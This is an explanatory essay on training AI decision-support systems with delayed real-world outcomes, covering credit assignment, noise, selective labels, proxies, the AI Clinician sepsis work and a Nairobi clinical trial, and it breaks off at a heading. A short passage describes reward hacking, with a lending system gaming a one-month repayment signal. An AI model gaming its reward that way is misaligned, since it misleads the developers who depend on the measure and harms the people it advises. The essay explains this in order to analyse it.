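# Delayed outcomes as rewards for AI decision-support systems, and the feedback signals that can replace them

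## How outcomes become rewards, and what goes wrong

A decision-support system is software that advises a person who makes the decision. Hospitals use such systems to help doctors choose treatments, and banks use them to screen loan applications. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now give similar advice to anyone who types in a question. The advice is meant to lead to a good real-world result, or outcome, such as a patient recovering or a borrower repaying a loan. Outcomes seem like the obvious thing to train on. A developer could record what happened after each piece of advice, then adjust the system to give more of the advice that turned out well.

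Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that makes adjustments of this kind. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that chooses actions, receives a number as feedback (the reward), and has to learn a rule for choosing (the policy) that makes the expected total of rewards as large as possible. For a decision-support system, an action is a piece of advice. The reward can be based on the outcome, such as 1 for a recovery and 0 for a death, but it can also be a doctor's mark out of ten or another program's verdict. Training pushes the system to increase that number in the same way in each case.

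### From reward to update

Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the system gives advice $a$ in situation $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the system's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the basic policy-gradient update, in a form that goes back to an early algorithm called REINFORCE:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

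The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the advice just given more likely. The reward is $r$, the baseline $b$ is usually an average of rewards, and $\eta$ is a small step size. If the reward is above average, the system becomes a little more likely to give the same advice in similar situations, and if it is below average, a little less likely. Training repeats this over thousands or millions of batches of cases.

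If all rewards fell between 70 and 80, then without the baseline $b$ even the worst advice would be strongly reinforced, and the system would improve only because better advice was reinforced slightly more. Subtracting the average reward removes a good deal of random variation from the updates. It leaves the expected update unchanged, because the last factor averages to zero over all the advice the policy might give. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), treats this variation as the central problem with the whole family of methods, because the gradient is easy to write down but hard to estimate without a great deal of scatter.

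The update has no term for why a reward was high, so any error in $r$ affects what the system learns. Outcomes make poor values of $r$ for four separate reasons: they come late, vary by chance, have many causes, and sometimes go unobserved.

### Delay

The outcome of a model's advice can arrive too late to help train its successor. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 (*Introducing Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, 60 days later (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). If a clinic consulted Opus 5 on its release day and checked on the patient 90 days later, the result would have come in on 22 October, a month after the release of Opus 5.5. Training would have ended even earlier, since a developer has to finish training a model before testing and releasing it. No 90-day outcome of the advice that Opus 5 gave to its customers can therefore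 have shaped Opus 5.5.

A long delay also makes it harder to learn which actions produced a result. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that most methods of assigning credit treat closeness in time as a clue to responsibility, so they reinforce the last few actions before a good result even when a much earlier action produced it. Their survey distinguishes two situations that are both called delay. In one, an early action helps only if later actions are also right. For example, picking up a key gains a player nothing until she opens the door. In the other, the result is slow to appear, and actions taken in the meantime hardly affect it. Medical and financial advice tends to involve both. A prescription needs weeks of correct dosing, and then its effect takes more weeks to become clear.

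Still, delay alone does not rule out learning from outcomes. A developer who keeps the case, the advice and the eventual outcome can train next year's model on this year's records. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) surveys methods that learn from previously collected data without gathering more. These methods are useful when new data is expensive, slow or risky to collect, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes it can be in clinical trials and online advertising.

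Old records need a correction because a different model produced them. One standard correction is the importance weight, which is the new model's probability of giving the recorded advice divided by the old model's. If the old model gave that advice in 20% of such cases and the new one would give it in 60%, the case counts three times as much. Ratios far from 1 can cause updates large enough to damage the model, so the widely used algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) removes the incentive to move the ratio outside a narrow range around 1.

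Weighting the records cannot supply an outcome for advice that the old system never gave. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025), methods that estimate the value of each action tend to assign high values to actions outside the records, where no evidence contradicts them, and developers add penalties to hold those estimates down. Developers who want to use late outcomes therefore need to plan for them, and it helps a great deal if the advice is deliberately varied while the records are collected. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used data of that kind, from people who made decisions with AI assistance under an exploratory policy.

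### Noise

A driver who takes the road her navigation app recommends may get stuck behind an accident even if the recommendation was good. Because a single result can't show whether it was good, judging it requires an average over many trips, and statisticians have a standard way to calculate how many are needed.

Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the formula for comparing two proportions:

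$$n = (z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates without and with the advice, and $n$ is the number of decisions needed in each group. The two $z$ values depend on how much error the tester will accept. By convention $\alpha$ is 5%, which means that a test of advice that has no effect will wrongly show a difference one time in twenty, and the first value is then 1.96. Power, $1-\beta$, is conventionally 80%, which means that if the advice really has the assumed effect, the test will detect it four times in five. The second value is then 0.84.

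Suppose advice raises the success rate from 50% to 52%. The squared sum of the $z$ values is about 7.85. The numerator of the fraction is 0.25 + 0.2496 = 0.4996 and the denominator is 0.02 squared, or 0.0004, so the fraction is 1,249. Multiplying this by 7.85 gives about 9,800. The tester therefore needs about 9,800 decisions with the advice and another 9,800 without it to establish one improvement in one kind of decision. The improvement is not trivial, since it means 20,000 more successes over a million decisions.

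Large effects need far smaller samples. In Gan's example, about 93 people per group are enough to detect a difference between rates of 30% and 50%. The sample-size formula divides by the square of the effect, so halving the effect quadruples the sample, as Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) note in *Statistical primer*. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% therefore takes roughly 39,000 decisions in each group. Most improvements to a system that already gives decent advice will be small.

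A developer does not need statistical proof before each update, since reinforcement learning adds up many small pushes and lets the errors cancel. A large model can also carry what it learns from one kind of case to another. But the pushes contain the same noise. Suppose that a system chooses equally often between advice A, which succeeds 52% of the time, and advice B, which succeeds 50% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and a baseline of 0.51. Each use of A then produces a push of +0.49 or −0.51. The average push is +0.01, about a fiftieth the size of a single push. After 2,500 uses of A, that average is still no larger than its standard error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the general point that estimates vary more where rewards are sparse and mostly 0 or 1, the form many outcomes take. Rare failures, such as those in the Nairobi clinics, make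 the problem worse.

### Attribution

The effect of a piece of advice is the outcome that followed it minus the outcome that would have followed without it. The second outcome is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same person at the same time under a different choice, and it can't be observed. If a man with a headache takes a tablet, drinks a glass of water and lies down in a dark room, and the headache is gone an hour later, he can't tell what the tablet did without knowing how he would have felt after the water and rest alone. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), on decisions that people and algorithms make together, treats this missing outcome as a central obstacle and criticizes common predictive methods for treating decisions and outcomes as if they were independent.

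In reinforcement learning, this problem is called credit assignment. One of the measures that Pignatelli and colleagues review, from Mesnard and colleagues (2021), is meant to separate the action's contribution to a result from that of luck, meaning everything the agent did not control at that moment. This is the right separation to aim for, but a program has to learn to estimate it from the same noisy outcomes.

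Developers who train language models on mathematics largely avoid this by repetition. In group relative policy optimization, the model writes many answers to one problem, a checking program scores each answer, and the method uses the group's average score as the baseline. Srivastava and Aggarwal give 64 or more answers as a typical group size. A bank can decide each application only once, so it sees one outcome and has no group to compare it with.

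In decision support, outcomes can also reward bad advice, because a person decides whether to follow it. Suppose a system advises a loan officer to refuse an applicant, but the officer approves the loan and the borrower repays every instalment. If the reward is 1 for a repaid loan, the update makes the system more likely to advise refusal in similar cases, even though the good result came from ignoring that advice.

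Recording the officer's decision beside the advice exposes the mismatch but does not show how to handle it. Throwing out the cases in which officers disregarded the advice would distort the rest, since people do not override advice at random. An experienced officer overrides it when she has noticed information that the system lacks. Developers also cannot easily simulate how people respond to advice. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives* justifies learning from real interactions on the grounds that researchers understand too little about how people use AI advice, and that plausible assumptions have failed. For example, many researchers expected explanations to help people judge when to rely on an AI system, but explanations generally do not.

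A cleaner method is to show the advice in randomly chosen cases, withhold it in the rest, and compare the average outcomes. This gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of showing the advice, but it requires a larger sample when some users don't follow it. If following the advice raises success by two percentage points but only half of the users follow it, and they are otherwise similar to the rest, the average rise is one point. The required sample then grows from 9,800 decisions per group to 39,000.

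Clinical trials have long faced the same dilution. Hickey and colleagues describe the Arterial Revascularization Trial, which began in 2004, enrolled 3,102 patients, and compared ten-year survival after two forms of heart bypass surgery. The newer operation used two chest arteries and the older one used a single artery. The trial's planners expected mortality of 25% with one form and 20% with the other. Of the patients assigned to the newer operation, 16.4% did not receive it, while 3.9% of the other group departed from their assignment. Surgeons in a trial are under more obligation to follow the plan than loan officers are to follow a recommendation on a screen.

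### Selective labels

When a bank refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. In machine learning, a label is the recorded answer attached to a case, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of hiring, where an employer sees job performance only for the people it hires. Judges learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if they release him.

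Kleinberg et al. and Lakkaraju et al. formalized the problem for machine learning in 2017, but medical researchers had encountered it much earlier. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the closely related idea of verification bias to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. If doctors send only some patients for the definitive test, estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can be wrong because those patients differ from the rest.

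Unlike noise, the uncertainty caused by unobserved outcomes does not shrink with more data of the same kind. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for loans, the bank approves 600, and 540 of those repay. The repayment rate among approved applicants is 90%. Among all applicants it could be anything from 54%, if none of the refused 400 would have repaid, to 94%, if all of them would have. The range would be just as wide with ten million applicants in the same proportions.

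A model trained on the 600 therefore estimates whether an applicant will repay given that a loan officer already expected them to. This is narrower than its users may think, since the bank wants predictions for everyone who applies. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this problem for predictions in general. Refused applicants may differ from approved ones with the same income and credit history, because the officer may have seen something in the interview that was never recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this complication in a setting where a judge makes the decisions. Its exact estimates assume that the recorded facts account for who was selected and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. For cases where the first assumption may not hold, the paper derives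 a range for particular measures of error.

The paper on expert consistency proposes another repair. Where experts consistently make the same decision, a developer can use that decision as the missing label. This works when the consistency comes from expertise, but it can also come from a lender's long-standing prejudice. A more dependable remedy is for the bank to approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse and see whether they repay. Banks can afford to do some of this, but judges and doctors mostly cannot do it.

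If uncorrected, the fault reinforces itself, because a system that has learned to advise refusing some group of applicants prevents the collection of the only evidence that could show the advice is wrong.

### What can stand in for the outcome

A proxy is any measure used in place of the outcome. Surrogates are proxies that occur earlier on the way to the outcome, such as a borrower's first few payments, and developers use them to estimate an effect that will show fully only later. Process measures record how someone made or carried out a decision, not what followed. Specialists can rate answers directly or write a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a person or program uses to score each answer. Forecasting questions that have already resolved provide real outcomes without the wait, but only for predictions, not for advice. In hindsight feedback, a rater judges the advice after seeing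 how things turned out, or how a simulation suggests they would. Approval depends least on later events, because an overseer judges immediately whether a proposed step is a good one to take.

All of these encourage reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Suppose a lender rewards its system for every loan still in good standing after one month. This measure is available quickly and is somewhat related to eventual repayment. But the system can score perfectly by recommending loans with no instalment due until the third month, whoever the borrowers are. The update contains only $r$, so it doesn't distinguish between raising $r$ by picking reliable borrowers and raising it by postponing the first payment. Rewarding actual outcomes doesn't prevent reward hacking either, since a system rewarded for the true repayment rate can do very well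 by recommending loans only to people who barely need one.

The same questions apply to every candidate reward, including the outcome itself, as when survival is the reward in sepsis care. How soon does the signal arrive? How much does it vary for reasons unrelated to the advice? How closely does it track the outcome people care about, and does it still do so once a system is trained to raise it? How easily can the system raise it without giving better advice?

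## Sepsis care: survival as the reward

Sepsis is a severe infection that makes the body's organs fail. Intensive-care doctors fight the infection and support the patient's circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They adjust the doses many times over the first few days, with little agreement on what the doses should be. Too little treatment deprives the organs of blood, but too much fluid also harms them. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a program that learned doses from hospital records, with survival as its only reward.

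The study used 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database covering five intensive-care units at one American teaching hospital. For each patient, the team divided up to 72 hours of data from around the onset of sepsis into four-hour steps, which allowed at most 18 decisions. Each step had 48 variables, including vital signs, blood tests and age. A clustering program sorted similar sets of readings into 750 groups, which served as the states. Each action combined one of five fluid dose levels with one of five vasopressor dose levels, giving 25 possible actions. The reward at the end of the stay was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. The reward at every earlier step was 0.

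### Credit for eighteen decisions

The AI Clinician discounted rewards by 0.99 a step, so a decision made $k$ steps before the end of a stay had an observed return of

$$G = 0.99^{k} \times (\pm 100)$$

In an 18-step stay that ends in survival, the first decision has a return of $0.99^{17} \times 100$, or 84, and the last has a return of 100. If the doctor gave far too little fluid at the first step and corrected the mistake at the fifth, the mistake would have a return of 84 and the correction 88. If the patient had died, both returns would have been negative. Each return depends on when the decision was made and how the stay ended, not on how good the decision was.

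The AI Clinician got around this by never crediting a single stay. From the training records it counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each dose. It then valued a dose by the states that the dose tends to lead to:

$$Q(s,a) = 0.99 \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the share of patients who moved from state $s$ to state $s'$ after dose $a$, and $V(s')$ is the value of the best available dose in the new state. At the end of a stay, the reward of ±100 replaces $V$. For example, if a moderate vasopressor dose leads 70% of patients to a state worth 80 and 30% to a state worth 20, its value is 0.99 × 62, or about 61. If giving no vasopressor leads half of patients to each state, its value is about 50. A good dose therefore gets credit even in a stay that ended in death, because its value depends on what usually follows it.

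This kind of averaging removes luck if there are enough patients. The team trained on 80% of the admissions, or 13,666, with an average of about 14.4 steps each. That gives roughly 197,000 decisions across 18,750 combinations of state and dose, or about ten per combination. Ten patients are too few to compare two doses, because with a survival rate of 80%, the standard error for ten patients is 13 percentage points. The decisions are also spread unevenly, since doctors use some combinations constantly and others never. The team therefore limited the system to doses that doctors gave fairly often. Even so, in 237 of the 750 states the system recommended a dose that patients had received at most 5% of the time.

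Data from more patients would not remove the bias caused by doctors' reasons for choosing a dose. Suppose the dose has no effect at all. Half of the patients in one state look worse than the other half in a way the 48 variables miss, and 40% of them die, compared with 10% of the rest. Doctors give the high dose to 80% of the patients who look worse and to 20% of the others. Then 34% of patients on the high dose die, compared with 16% of those on the low dose, and these rates would be the same with a million patients.

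The distortion can also go in the opposite direction. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a later study by some of the same team, acknowledges that the data probably still included dying patients whose doctors had deliberately left low blood pressure untreated. These patients' records show a low dose followed by death, but their poor prognosis explained both.

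### Testing a policy on old records

The team could not simply hand the system to patients to see whether it worked. Researchers in this position use offline evaluation, which means estimating from the records of one policy, here the doctors', how patients would have fared under another. The usual tool is the importance weight, which for a whole stay becomes a product of one ratio per decision. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give it as

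$$\rho = \prod_{t=0}^{T} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_e$ is the policy under evaluation and $\pi_b$ is the doctors' policy. Each stay's return counts in proportion to its $\rho$.

These products quickly become extreme. Suppose the new policy always recommends one combination of doses, and doctors happen to give that combination 30% of the time. If each match is independent of the last, doctors will match the policy throughout a 14-step stay about once in 21 million stays. All other stays get a weight of zero. Evaluators reduce this problem by giving the other doses a small probability. They also often divide the weights by their sum, a method called weighted importance sampling, which reduces the variance but introduces some bias.

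A few patients can still dominate the result. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2019) tested its policies on a quarter of a cohort of 15,415 patients. Most of the larger normalized weights lay between 0.0001 and 0.001, but a few were around 0.1, so each of those patients counted as much as nearly 400 average ones.

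Sparse terminal rewards make this worse. A reward that arrives only at the end of a stay has to be multiplied by the ratios for every step, whereas a reward at the third step needs only the first three. At 30% agreement, about one stay in 37 matches for three steps. Peng and colleagues gave up on mortality as the objective because they could not reliably evaluate policies on it. They were well placed to judge this, since their co-authors included Komorowski and Omer Gottesman, whose own work had shown how variable such estimates are on healthcare data.

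For the AI Clinician, the team built 500 versions and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound. They tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, using deaths in hospital because 90-day results were unavailable. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the system and 56.9 for the doctors. On a scale from −100 to +100, and ignoring the discount, 84.5 corresponds to survival of about 92%. Actual hospital mortality among these patients was 16.4%, so the estimate implies that better dosing of two familiar treatments would halve deaths. That is hard to believe in a field where, according to the same paper, attempts at new treatments over 10 to 15 years had all failed to reduce mortality.

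The paper's other main evidence was that patients whose doses came closest to the recommendations had the lowest mortality. But when a patient needs hardly any treatment and gets hardly any, the dose will be close to a sensible recommendation and the patient will usually live.

Jeter and colleagues criticized the work within months, in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They built their own version and found that in most runs a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors did. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that evaluating a no-drug policy discards every record in which a patient received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest patients. They argued that the same effect could not explain the AI Clinician's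 score, because in the test hospitals it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time.

The reply shows that the system had not simply learned to withhold treatment. But Komorowski and colleagues concede in it that the estimator can give a useless policy a high score by changing which patients count. A milder form of that bias could raise the score of a policy that does recommend drugs. The reply is stronger on other points. Jeter and colleagues had used only 5,366 patients, all of whom received both treatments, so their version could not learn when to start either one. They also based criticism of the system on one patient's chart, which came from their own model. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that offline evaluation is very difficult and that little can be inferred where two policies disagree. They described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept,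 far from ready for clinical use.

Later figures give more reason for doubt. Using MIMIC-III records, Festor and colleagues estimated the original system's value at 99.5 and the doctors' at 0. If those values mean what they did in 2018, nearly every patient would survive under the system and half would die under the doctors, but 18.9% of the MIMIC-III patients in the original study died within 90 days.

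### Rewards that arrive sooner

A reward at every step would make both credit assignment and evaluation easier. Jeter and colleagues thought the system should take account of short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels had sometimes led to worse long-term survival. They added that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good".

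Many researchers have used such numbers anyway. Raghu and colleagues (2017) built a reward from lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and the SOFA score, which measures how badly the organs are failing. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, give a version of it:

$$r_t = c_0 \tanh\Big(\sum_k \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{SOFA}_{t,k} > 0]\Big) + c_1(\mathrm{SOFA}_{t+1} - \mathrm{SOFA}_t) + c_2 \tanh(v_{t+1} - v_t) + \mathbf{1}[t=T]\, r_{\text{outcome}}$$

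The first term counts the organ systems $k$ that are impaired, the second measures the change in the total score, and the third measures the change in lactate $v$. The $\tanh$ function limits the effect of large values. Negative coefficients turn all three into penalties, and the last term adds a reward for survival at the end. If $c_1$ is −0.1, for example, a rise in SOFA from 6 to 8 immediately lowers the reward by 0.2.

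When Raghu and colleagues trained a system on a reward of this type, it recommended less aggressive treatment for the most severe cases. They attributed this to the small number of severe cases in the data. Gottesman and colleagues (2018), as reported by Riachi and colleagues, offer a different explanation. Doctors nearly always treat severe sepsis aggressively, and severe patients have high SOFA scores, which the reward penalizes. Aggressive treatment was therefore associated with low rewards in the data, and the system had no records of untreated severe patients from which to learn that doing nothing is worse.

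Peng and colleagues used a predicted risk of death instead. They trained a small neural network $f$ to estimate the probability that a patient with observations $o$ would die, and rewarded each step by the fall in the log-odds of death:

$$r(o, a, o') = \log \frac{f(o)}{1-f(o)} - \log \frac{f(o')}{1-f(o')}$$

A fall in predicted risk from 20% to 10% earns a reward of 0.81, and a fall from 10% to 5% earns 0.75. Without discounting, the rewards over a stay sum to the log-odds at the start minus the log-odds at the end, because the intermediate values cancel. A policy therefore scores well if it leaves patients in a state similar to that of patients who survived.

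However, $f$ was trained on patients whom doctors went on to treat. If 15% of patients with a certain low blood pressure died, that was the death rate when doctors responded in their usual way. Under a policy that responds differently, the same reading might carry a 40% risk of death, but the reward would still be based on 15%. A surrogate like this must still predict survival under the new policy, and old records can't establish that it does.

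The reward may also favour heavy treatment, since a drug that raises blood pressure can lower the predicted risk whether or not it helps the patient. One of Peng and colleagues' policies recommended the highest dose of both treatments 3.8 times as often as doctors gave it. They blamed the neural network's handling of unfamiliar cases, which is plausible, but the reward could also have contributed.

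There is a way to add early rewards without changing which policy is best. Riachi and colleagues describe potential-based shaping, a result of Ng and colleagues from 1999. A developer picks any function $\Phi$ of the patient's state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the original reward at each step, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a stay the additions collapse:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

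If $\Phi$ is zero when the stay ends, the shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which was fixed before the first dose. The policy gets quicker feedback, but its choices can't change this total. Riachi and colleagues point out that neither of the two sepsis rewards has this form. Peng and colleagues' reward comes close, but it replaces the survival reward, whereas shaping would add to it. Shaping also preserves the original objective, so it doesn't make policies any easier to evaluate on survival.

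Festor and colleagues kept the survival reward but subtracted 30 points for each of four kinds of dangerous decision, such as giving no vasopressor and almost no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. Doctors had made such decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 data points. The original AI Clinician chose them at 20,079, so rewarding survival had done little to discourage them. The retrained system chose them at 18,929. The penalty depends on the decision rather than the outcome, so it can be applied immediately and isn't affected by luck. It can still penalize a good decision for a particular patient, since doctors sometimes have good reasons for an unusual blood pressure target.

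### Two rewards from 2026

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, took survival out of the training reward and used it to choose between rewards. In their system, medR, a language model reads statistics about each clinical measurement and selects the important ones, and clinicians check the selection. The model then writes several candidate reward functions as computer code, each of the form

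$$R = \big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}, t+1) - \Phi(s_t, t)\big] - \lambda\, C(a_t)$$

The health score $\Phi$ is higher when measurements are close to normal, gives less weight to old measurements, and shrinks as the stay goes on. The last term penalises heavy treatment. The method chooses among candidate rewards by checking how well each one's total over a stay correlates with a combination of survival and stable organ function. Two other checks favour fresh data and efficient treatment. Mortality still partly influences the design, because its correlation with each measurement is among the statistics given to the language model.

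The argument for this arrangement is that survival in intensive care is so noisy that a policy trained on it alone can learn spurious links between treatment and survival. Xu and colleagues also object to the 90-day horizon, arguing that a system penalized for a death 60 days after discharge might learn that stabilizing and discharging patients is a mistake. Their own survival-only baseline used death in intensive care as the outcome. This makes it easier to attribute the outcome to treatment, but it counts a patient who dies after going home as a success. Komorowski and colleagues had chosen 90 days because long-term survival is what matters to patients.

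In the sepsis experiment, on 7,501 patients from a newer version of the same database, Xu and colleagues compared policies by weighted importance sampling:

| Training reward | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| None (the doctors' own decisions) | −54.50 |
| Survival only | −45.34 |
| SOFA at each step | −13.12 |
| SOFA and survival combined | −17.73 |
| medR, best version | −12.37 |

The paper reports the improvement from −54.50 to −12.37 as a 77.3% gain over clinicians. However, these values measure yet another reward, written by a different language model, rather than survival. A reward given at every step is likely to favour policies trained on the same kind of reward. medR's lead over the plain SOFA reward is also small, with overlapping confidence intervals. The experiment gives some reason to prefer frequent rewards to a single late one, but little reason to think that the medR policy would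 save more patients.

Tan and colleagues took their reward from discharge summaries, the accounts that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital or dies. A language model read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5. On 150 summaries it agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another (kappa, a measure of agreement in which 1 is perfect, was 0.910 and 0.917). The team then trained a reward function on pairs of patients with different scores, so that the better course would have the higher total reward $R$. In the standard Bradley-Terry model, which they adapted,

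$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}$$

is the probability that patient $i$ had the better course, and a lead of 1 point in total reward makes this probability 73%.

This signal still reflects survival, since patients who died score 1 or 2 and those who lived score 3 to 5. It also separates survivors who recovered well from those who barely recovered, whom a reward of ±100 treats as identical. In the main cohort of 25,370 stays, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.48 with days alive without organ support, compared with 0.38 for a mortality-only reward. Its correlation with death was slightly weaker, at −0.57 compared with −0.64. Patients whose doctors departed from the policy trained on the learned reward were more likely to die, to a similar degree as those whose doctors departed from the mortality-trained policy. Agreement with the new policy was associated with better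 recovery, and the pattern held in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

Tan and colleagues present these results as associations, since nobody had assigned patients to one policy or the other. Summaries also can't recover information that the outcome omits. For example, two patients can receive identical care and get scores of 1 and 5 because one was unlucky.

### Better algorithms

Changing the learning method may help when the data cannot be improved. In *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, Nanayakkara (2022) trained a standard method on 18,472 sepsis patients, with a reward of +1 for leaving intensive care alive and −1 for dying there. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median value it assigned to patients in their last 24 hours of life was above 0.75. He then replaced the fixed discount on future rewards with each patient's estimated chance of surviving the next hour, and the new values separated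 dying patients from survivors much more clearly. He notes that a method can estimate how ill patients are wrongly and still rank their treatments correctly, and he does not claim that the new policy treats patients better.

Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, went at the credit problem directly. Their method learns to guess, from a later reward, which action the program had taken earlier. It then weights the reward for each action by

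$$\frac{h(a \mid s, R)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

where $h$ is the probability of the action given the later reward $R$, and $\pi$ is its probability beforehand. If a program takes an action half the time, but took it in 75% of the cases that ended well, the action's weight is 1.5. If the reward gives no clue to the action, every weight is 1 and the reward has no effect on the policy.

The team tested this in a game in which a paddle has to catch a falling fruit 39 steps later, earning +1 for a catch and −1 for a miss. The paddle responds only during the first few steps and then locks, so locking it earlier lengthens the delay between action and outcome. At every step before the last, the program also receives a random reward unrelated to its actions. This let the researchers vary delay and noise separately. With large random rewards of ±1.5 and a lock after four steps, the hindsight method did well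 and a standard actor-critic method, which passes credit back step by step, failed almost entirely. When the random rewards shrank to ±0.5, the standard method was best at nearly every delay. It also did clearly better in a simulated moon landing, where useful feedback closely follows each action.

So a better algorithm can help when long delay and heavy noise occur together, as they seem to in sepsis, but the game differs from a hospital in two ways. First, the program in the game picks its own actions and knows their probabilities, so there are no hidden reasons behind its choices. A method that infers a doctor's dose from a patient's death would mix the effect of the dose with the effects of whatever made the doctor choose it. Second, the hindsight model needs new data each time the policy changes. The program in the game could play for a million steps, whereas MIMIC-III has a fixed set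 of patients treated under the old policy.

### From records to the bedside

All of these sepsis results are retrospective. They come from patients whom doctors had already treated on their own judgement, so none of them shows that a patient did better because a doctor followed a system's advice. Imperial College London announced in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that the team planned to trial the AI Clinician in UK hospitals. In 2022, Festor and colleagues still called for more assessment in clinical use and recommended further retrospective validation before field testing.

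The size of a prospective trial would depend on how much the system helps and how often doctors follow it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which studied clinicians' acceptance of recommendations from a model based on the AI Clinician, cites an estimate that such models could cut sepsis mortality from around 13% to around 5%. A trial with about 200 patients in each group could detect an effect that large, according to the sample-size formula for two proportions.

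A smaller effect would still be worthwhile. Komorowski and colleagues estimated in 2018 that reducing mortality by a few percent would save tens of thousands of lives a year worldwide. A trial would need about 17,000 patients in each group to detect a fall in mortality from 13% to 12%, or about 70,000 in each group if doctors followed the system's advice for only half of their patients.

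## Nairobi clinics: outcomes too rare to measure

Researchers in Kenya have run the kind of prospective trial that the sepsis systems still lack, but of a different system and with much healthier patients. Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. In January 2025, Penda gave about half of its officers AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit.

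*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software works. When an officer fills in a field such as the diagnosis or the medications and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to the model, with a summary of clinical guidelines and some example responses. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before continuing, although she can leave her decision unchanged.

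AI Consult is a general model that follows written instructions, and it was not trained on patient outcomes. But a developer who wanted to train such a system on outcomes would need results like those of Penda's patients, and the trial shows how informative such results can be.

### The trial and its main result

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use the same record system with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51). They randomized officers rather than patients because an officer could apply what she learned from the tool on one visit to the next. They enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025.

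The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event, and a third decided if they could not agree.

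Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 means fewer failures with the tool, and for events this rare it approximates the ratio of failure rates. The interval includes 1, so the difference is not statistically significant. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

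### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

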